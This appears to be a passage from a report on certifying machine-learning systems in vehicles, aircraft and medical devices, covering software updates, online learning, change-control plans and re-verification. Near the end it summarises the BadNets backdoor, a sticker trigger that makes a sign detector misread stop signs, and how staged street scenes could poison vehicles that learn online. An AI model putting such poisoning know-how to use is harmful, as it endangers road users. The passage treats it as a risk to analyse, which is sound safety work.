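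EASA can issue such a certificate before its general AI rules are in place by writing special conditions, which are requirements for a novel feature that the existing specifications don't cover. Soudain mentioned updates to special conditions for large aeroplanes, and said that continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detector in service. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* treats safety-critical uses as a future step and predicts that manufacturers will begin with narrowly defined applications. It names no certified system, but it is too general to show that none exists.

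Even a confirmed certificate would set only a modest precedent if a pilot is still watching outside the aircraft, as with the system that reads signs aloud.

### A survey of developers

Published cases don't show how often developers seek certification. When Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers about it for *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, 24% of the 41 people who answered the question, or about ten, said their system had gone through a certification process.

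The paper appeared in 2025, but the researchers collected the answers between April and June 2019, before most guidance on learned components existed. They invited their own contacts, research paper authors, and members of mailing lists, and asked people to pass the invitation on. Of the respondents who named their industry, 40% worked in space and only 9% in the car industry. If the 41 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 39%, but the uncertainty is larger because they weren't randomly chosen.

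The certifications in the survey also differ from the approvals in this section, because the standards respondents named were those of NASA, a set of US security guidelines, or their own organisation's. The question also went to people who had used model-based software engineering, in which developers work from a formal model of the software, but had not necessarily built an autonomous system. Only about seven of the 58 autonomous components in the survey (12%) used machine learning, and the paper doesn't report how many of these belonged to certified systems. The survey shows that certification was far from universal among these developers, but it can't give a rate for learning-enabled systems, in 2019 or now. The researchers are repeating the survey, which would be much more useful with a larger sample and a separate question about legal approval.

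### Limits, secrecy and monitoring

The road authorities dealt with uncertainty by limiting what the system was allowed to do. Germany restricted the speed and the type of road, and California at first restricted the district and the hours. RDW accepted a wide range of roads but required a human supervisor. Supervision is a less reliable safeguard than a limit on speed or location, because a car can measure its speed and position quite accurately but can only estimate whether the driver is paying attention. Even an attentive driver may react too late.

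These authorities also published little of the evidence behind their decisions. California is the most open, because it publishes the companies' collision reports, but the Cruise case shows how much that openness depends on what a company chooses to disclose. In Germany and the Netherlands, outsiders mostly have to trust the authority's conclusion. The conclusion may well be right, but if it is wrong, nobody else can find the mistake, and other countries may copy it.

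Secrecy is a bigger problem when the authority relies heavily on monitoring after approval. If nobody can demonstrate a low rate of serious crashes beforehand, the service record is part of the evidence for the approval as well as a check on it. A useful public record would need only the distance driven, the number of crashes under a fixed definition, the conditions in which they happened and the software version. None of these would reveal how the network works.

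## Whether a certificate can cover a system that keeps changing

If a crash record names the software version, readers can identify which network it describes. When the manufacturer retrains that network, somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

Suppose the delivery vehicle runs version 4.2 of its pedestrian detector. Its engineers stage 500 crossings by people carrying mattresses and other large objects, and the detector misses the person in 40 of them. The engineers add 2,000 labelled images of such people to the training data and retrain the detector. Version 4.3 misses nobody in 500 new crossings. The camera, processor, network architecture and permitted streets are the same, but nearly every weight has changed.

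### What survives a small retraining

The old image labels are still correct, and the evidence about the brakes and the conventional guard still holds because it doesn't depend on the weights. The 60,000 recorded encounters remain useful, but the result "no failures" applies only to version 4.2. If each recording lasts ten seconds, the set contains 167 hours of video, and 100 processors can repeat the test in under two hours. A retrained planner would be harder to test because it would steer differently from the recorded vehicle, so the engineers would need new drives or a simulator.

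The rest of the safety case can stay as it is if version 4.3 still meets the guarantee that the other components rely on, that all but 1 in 20,000 pedestrians are reported by the time they are 25 metres away. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such guarantees as versioned contracts and revising them along with the model, the training data and the ODD. They list certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem.

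Using the same recordings for every version gradually weakens the result, because each new version has another chance to pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of 50 versions, the team can allow each one only a 0.1% chance of passing wrongly:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05/50 = 0.001

For p = 1/20,000, this takes about 138,000 recordings instead of 60,000. Even then, the team must not train on the recordings or use the system's failures on them to design the next version.

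The manufacturer can handle change in four ways, and the surviving evidence differs.

| Case | What survives | What somebody must produce again |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model: 4.2 stays in service | All of it, while conditions stay the same | Evidence that the ODD and the assumptions still hold |
| Update with approval each time | Old labels and recordings, evidence about brakes and guard | Checks on the new images, all test results and proofs about the network, and the authority's decision |
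| Update within limits agreed in advance | The same, plus the authority's decision on tests and pass marks | The same checks, results and proofs, which the manufacturer compares with the pass marks |
| Online learning | Evidence about brakes, guard and the learning program | Results and proofs about the network after every change |

The last row is impractical without some other safeguard. If the vehicle adjusted its weights once a minute while driving at 10 metres per second, it would go through about 1,700 versions between one pedestrian entering its path and the next.

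### How regulators treat updates to road vehicles

Under UN Regulation No. 156, manufacturers must assess whether an update affects an approval. If it does, the approval authority can accept that the existing approval still covers the vehicle or ask for more tests. The UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, adopted amendments on software identification and updates in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

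Industry has accepted this procedure for AI. In the discussion of UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval before deployment if it is relevant to type approval. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, added that developers would need to freeze and test such software first. The same agency later praised CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) for its sequence of developing, testing, freezing and deploying. (CLEPA represents European parts suppliers.)

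UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the World Forum's own statement on the subject, recommends that updates to AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification. The text began as a resolution but became guidance because it wasn't mature enough, so it isn't binding. It also doesn't settle whether version 4.3 significantly modifies a certified function. The function, stopping for pedestrians, is the same, but its performance has changed for some pedestrians. A manufacturer could call this change insignificant, but an authority that cares about the miss rate should disagree until it has seen new test results.

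It is less clear whether the UN rules of 2026 forbid online learning. The law firm Bennett Jones, writing on Mondaq, uses the heading "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but says the framework "assumes" that the vehicle does not learn in ways that change its driving in real time. An authority could enforce a prohibition, whereas an assumption in the explanatory part would mean only that the drafters wrote the requirements without learning vehicles in mind.

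The indirect evidence suggests an assumption rather than an explicit prohibition. Global technical regulations come with an explanatory statement of technical rationale. In December 2025 CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper on the draft whose title, as GlobalAutoRegs records it, refers to a "statement on use of artificial intelligence". NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main groups of provisions in the draft, and none of them concerns learning. But the draft could still contain a clause on learning under one of those headings, and both documents concern the global regulation and not No. 185, so the prohibition is unconfirmed. Even without it, a vehicle that learned online would have difficulty under Regulation No. 156, because its approval-relevant software would keep changing without anyone assessing the changes.

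The experts are still working on how to handle updates. A planning paper from spring 2026 lists "system updates and thresholds" for further work (GlobalAutoRegs), and the working group expects to deliver its final amendments by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft did not make clear how manufacturers should manage changes to the ODD after certification. The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would go furthest, since it is meant to avoid re-approval of model updates altogether (GlobalAutoRegs). The authority would then rely on the manufacturer's process for controlling changes.

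### Aircraft, the AI Act and machinery

EASA does not currently accept online learning. Its proposed rules exclude it, and its guidance has focused on models that developers train and freeze before approval. Its newer concept paper covers reinforcement learning, but this doesn't necessarily involve online learning, because developers can train such a system in a simulator and then freeze it.

A retrained machine-learning model in an aircraft would go through the ordinary procedure for design changes. EASA distinguishes minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, from major ones. An approved design organisation can approve many minor changes itself, so who approves the retrained model depends largely on how the organisation classifies the new weights. Adding only a few training images does not guarantee that the effect will be small.

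The EU AI Act allows for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and the technical documentation describes them. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements. A statement such as "the system will improve with experience" would hardly be enough, because an assessor can't check it against anything.

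Article 43's permission for predetermined changes doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the Omnibus, machinery. The requirements that the Commission must take into account for those products include one in Article 15 on feedback loops, where a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next, but they don't include Article 43, which sets out a procedure. Autonomous vehicles may therefore never have a similar permission unless legislators write one for them.

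The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess some learned safety functions. It also prohibits self-evolving control systems from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A warehouse robot could therefore learn better routes, as long as something other than the learning system keeps it inside its area.

### The precedent from medicine

Since December 2022, American law has allowed manufacturers to change a medical device without a new application if they follow a predetermined change control plan that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan should contain three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. In February 2020, before the law was passed, the FDA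 authorised a program that guides users through a heart ultrasound, and the manufacturer's application included such a plan.

A plan for the pedestrian detector could permit new training images and new weights, but not a new camera, a new architecture or operation on new streets. Each version would have to miss no pedestrians in 60,000 fresh recordings, and pass 500 staged crossings with large objects and a timing test. The manufacturer would install it on ten vehicles first and keep the old version ready to reinstall.

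The plan must hold every version to the same pass mark. If it let each version be 5% worse than the one before, the miss rate could more than double in 15 updates. The plan must also limit retries. A network that misses exactly 1 pedestrian in 20,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test on the recordings, but if the team trains 20 such networks and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

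The FDA's plans show that a regulator can approve a method of change in advance, but they are weaker evidence that doing so would be safe for vehicles. A doctor can check a program's reading against the same scan, and a later biopsy may show whether it was right. A driverless vehicle has no such reviewer, and there is often no record of the people it failed to detect.

### Permits that widen as evidence grows

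Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu proposed a more flexible scheme in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*. An authority would certify specific uses in specific contexts, then revise the list as evidence arrives. It might first certify the delivery vehicle to carry parcels in a fenced depot, later add quiet streets at 5 metres per second, and withdraw that permission after too many near misses. They argue for the approach but don't test it on a real fleet.

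Aviation has done something similar with engines. In 1985 the FAA began to let twin-engine airliners fly up to 120 minutes from the nearest suitable airport if their engines had proved reliable enough in service. In 1988 it extended this to 180 minutes for engines with a lower rate of shutdowns, about one per 50,000 hours. This worked well, but an engine runs in much the same conditions three hours from an airport as two, whereas a detector moved from a depot to a street has to detect new kinds of people. Dynamic certification depends on the assumption that results in the old conditions predict results in the new ones.

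Even when conditions stay the same, the steps have to be small. By the 3/n rule, a vehicle that has had n encounters without a failure could average 3m/n failures in the next m encounters. If the authority accepts at most 0.3 expected failures per step, m can be at most a tenth of n. Increasing the vehicle's experience tenfold would then take 25 steps. Larger steps are reasonable if a supervisor or a low speed makes most failures harmless.

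### Systems that check their own certificates

Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018) that the system itself should check whether it still meets the regulator's requirements while it operates. They describe an architecture for doing this in a verifiably correct way but report no trial of a certified product.

The delivery vehicle could do this for its brakes. It has to confirm a pedestrian, react and stop within 25 metres, which gives the condition

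1.2v + v²/2a + 0.5 ≤ 25

where 1.2 seconds covers confirmation and braking delay, and 0.5 metres covers sensor error. With a deceleration a of 4 metres per second squared, the speed v can be 10 metres per second. If the vehicle measures only 3 because its tyres have worn, it recalculates the limit as 9 and slows down. Nobody needs to issue a new certificate, since the authority approved the formula.

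The vehicle can't measure its own miss rate, because it has no record of the people it failed to detect. Even a laser scanner would reveal only some of them. Run-time self-certification therefore assumes that the vehicle can measure everything that might invalidate the certificate. It also needs a checker that doesn't learn, because a checker that kept changing would raise the same doubt about its own certificate.

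### Licences modelled on those for people

Drivers and pilots keep learning after they get a licence, and nobody re-examines them after every journey. Tate and colleagues' licensing scheme for the US Air Force, described earlier, was meant for adaptive systems. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, proposed in 2019 that authorities adapt human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. A machine could start with a restricted licence, gain privileges through tests and experience, and undergo regular checks, as airline pilots do in simulators.

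A 2011 Cochrane review found that graduated licensing, which limits when and with whom new drivers may drive, reduced crashes among teenagers. There is no comparable trial of restricted licences for machines.

A driving examination can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about the candidate. For example, the examiner doesn't need to test whether a 17-year-old can recognise a person carrying a mattress. In a 40-minute test at top speed, the delivery vehicle would cover 24 kilometres, with about a 2% chance that anyone would step into its path. The licensing analogy holds only if good performance on a small sample indicates general competence, which experience supports for people but not for neural networks.

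### Reusing old proofs

Incremental re-verification tries to avoid starting again after each change. The small network in the section on proofs was f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), with a proof that f(x) is at least 0.25 for x from 0.4 to 0.6. The proof split the range at 0.5. Suppose retraining produces

g(x) = ReLU(1.02x) − ReLU(2.1x − 1.05)

The same split gives lower bounds of 0.408 and 0.30, so the proof can be updated by redoing the arithmetic, without a new search. If the second term were ReLU(3x − 1.5), the lower bound on the upper piece would be only 0.21, and one more split, at 0.55, would settle the question.

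*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool built on this principle. On average, it was 3.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) gives conditions under which engineers need to analyse only a small part of a changed network, and reports a trial of them on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that steered by camera. These methods assume that the new network resembles the old one internally. Engineers can make that more likely by continuing to train from the old weights, because retraining from random weights would leave little to reuse.

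Test results can be passed on in a similar way. A new network can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree:

P(new wrong) ≤ P(old wrong) + P(disagreement)

Counting disagreements between the old and new versions requires no labels, so the team can use every kilometre the fleet has driven. If the old miss rate and the disagreement rate are each at most 1 in 20,000, the new miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000. But the bound gets looser with every update, and retraining that corrects mistakes is supposed to cause disagreements, each of which people then have to review.

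### Learning within proven limits

Engineers can also prove a property for every network that learning could produce. Suppose the software stops each of the three constants in f(x), which are 1, 2 and 1, from moving by more than 5%. When the second neuron is active, the lowest possible output is

0.95x − (2.1x − 0.95) = 0.95 − 1.15x

which is at least 0.26 on the range. When it is inactive, the output is at least 0.38. One proof therefore covers all the permitted networks, including g. The engineers only have to verify the few lines of code that enforce the 5% limit.

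Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues used a more ambitious version in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). The controller starts with a small set of states from which it provably returns to balance. It experiments only inside this set, learns how the machine moves, and enlarges the set as its uncertainty shrinks. In simulation, it learned to balance a pendulum without letting it fall. The guarantee depends on the machine moving about as smoothly and regularly as it does in the mathematical model, so a joint that suddenly slips could invalidate the guarantee.

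NASA tested online learning in a modified F-15 whose neural network adjusted the controls in flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 on flights that imitated a jammed tail surface. With learning switched on, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot and the controls worked against each other. Simulations had not predicted this mix of results. Test pilots could switch the network off, but passengers in a driverless vehicle can't safely do that unless it has a backup.

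Proven limits and run-time assurance cannot usefully constrain learning in a pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify "recognises every pedestrian" as a property to protect.

### Evidence that doesn't carry over

A new version can be better on average and worse for some people. Suppose version 4.2 misses 1 pedestrian in 4,000 because of the mattresses. Version 4.3 detects those people but misses half of all wheelchair users, who make up 1 in 5,000 pedestrians. Its miss rate has fallen to 1 in 10,000, yet wheelchair users are in much greater danger than before. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of regression in image classifiers, where more accurate models misclassified images that their predecessors had classified correctly.

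Online learning makes changes to a system harder to notice. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that a network that had learned to add one to a number quickly lost that ability while learning to add two. Similarly, a vehicle that learned all winter from people in heavy coats might get worse at recognising people in summer clothes, without any engineer having decided to change it.

If each vehicle learns separately, the fleet also stops being one product. CLEPA's expert raised this as a regulatory problem during the discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). The Russian expert had called it impossible to verify the performance of AI systems, and CLEPA's expert answered that statistical and black-box tests can verify it. Those tests need enough results from the same network. If a thousand identical vehicles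 each have 60 encounters and no misses, their combined record supports an upper bound of 1 in 20,000 on the miss rate. If the vehicles have diverged, that bound applies only to their average miss rate, and each vehicle's own record supports an upper bound of only 1 in 20.

Attackers can exploit learning too. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a detector trained to read stop signs correctly unless they had a small sticker on them. This trigger made it report a speed limit instead. The detector did well on ordinary test images, so testing on those would not have exposed the flaw. The flaw survived when the researchers retrained the network for Swedish signs, and accuracy fell by about 25% on images with the trigger. An attacker would normally need access to the training data, but if vehicles learn from what they record on the street, anyone can stage scenes for them to record.

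A vehicle that labels its own training data can corrupt that data without any attacker. Whenever its current software fails to detect a person carrying a mattress, it labels the street as empty. Training on that label trains the network to treat people carrying mattresses as background.

### Frozen models go out of date

Keeping version 4.2 forever is not safe either. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tracked models on 32 data sets from several industries and found that performance declined over time in 91% of cases. The study didn't cover vehicle cameras, so that percentage can't be applied to them, but streets also change. Electric scooters were rare in most cities before 2018 and common soon afterwards.

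Suppose a new kind of cargo scooter becomes popular, and 1 in 100 people who enter the vehicle's path is riding one. If the frozen network misses 2% of these riders, they alone account for 1 missed person in every 5,000 who enter the path, four times the whole allowance. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 100 kilometres a day would miss one of these riders about every 50 days. If the manufacturer had a tested correction ready and approval took six months, the fleet would miss three or four more in that time. Some delay is worth accepting, because a bad update could do more harm than missing these riders, but a certificate that slows every correction also leads to injuries.

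This is a good argument for approving limits and pass marks in advance, but a much weaker one for online learning. Scooters spread over months, so there is time to collect images from the whole fleet, retrain one network and test it before anyone installs it. Learning in the vehicle has a clear advantage only when something changes faster than any update could arrive, as when a control surface jams in flight. In such cases the system mostly has to adjust to its own motion, which it can measure, and engineers can limit the adjustment.
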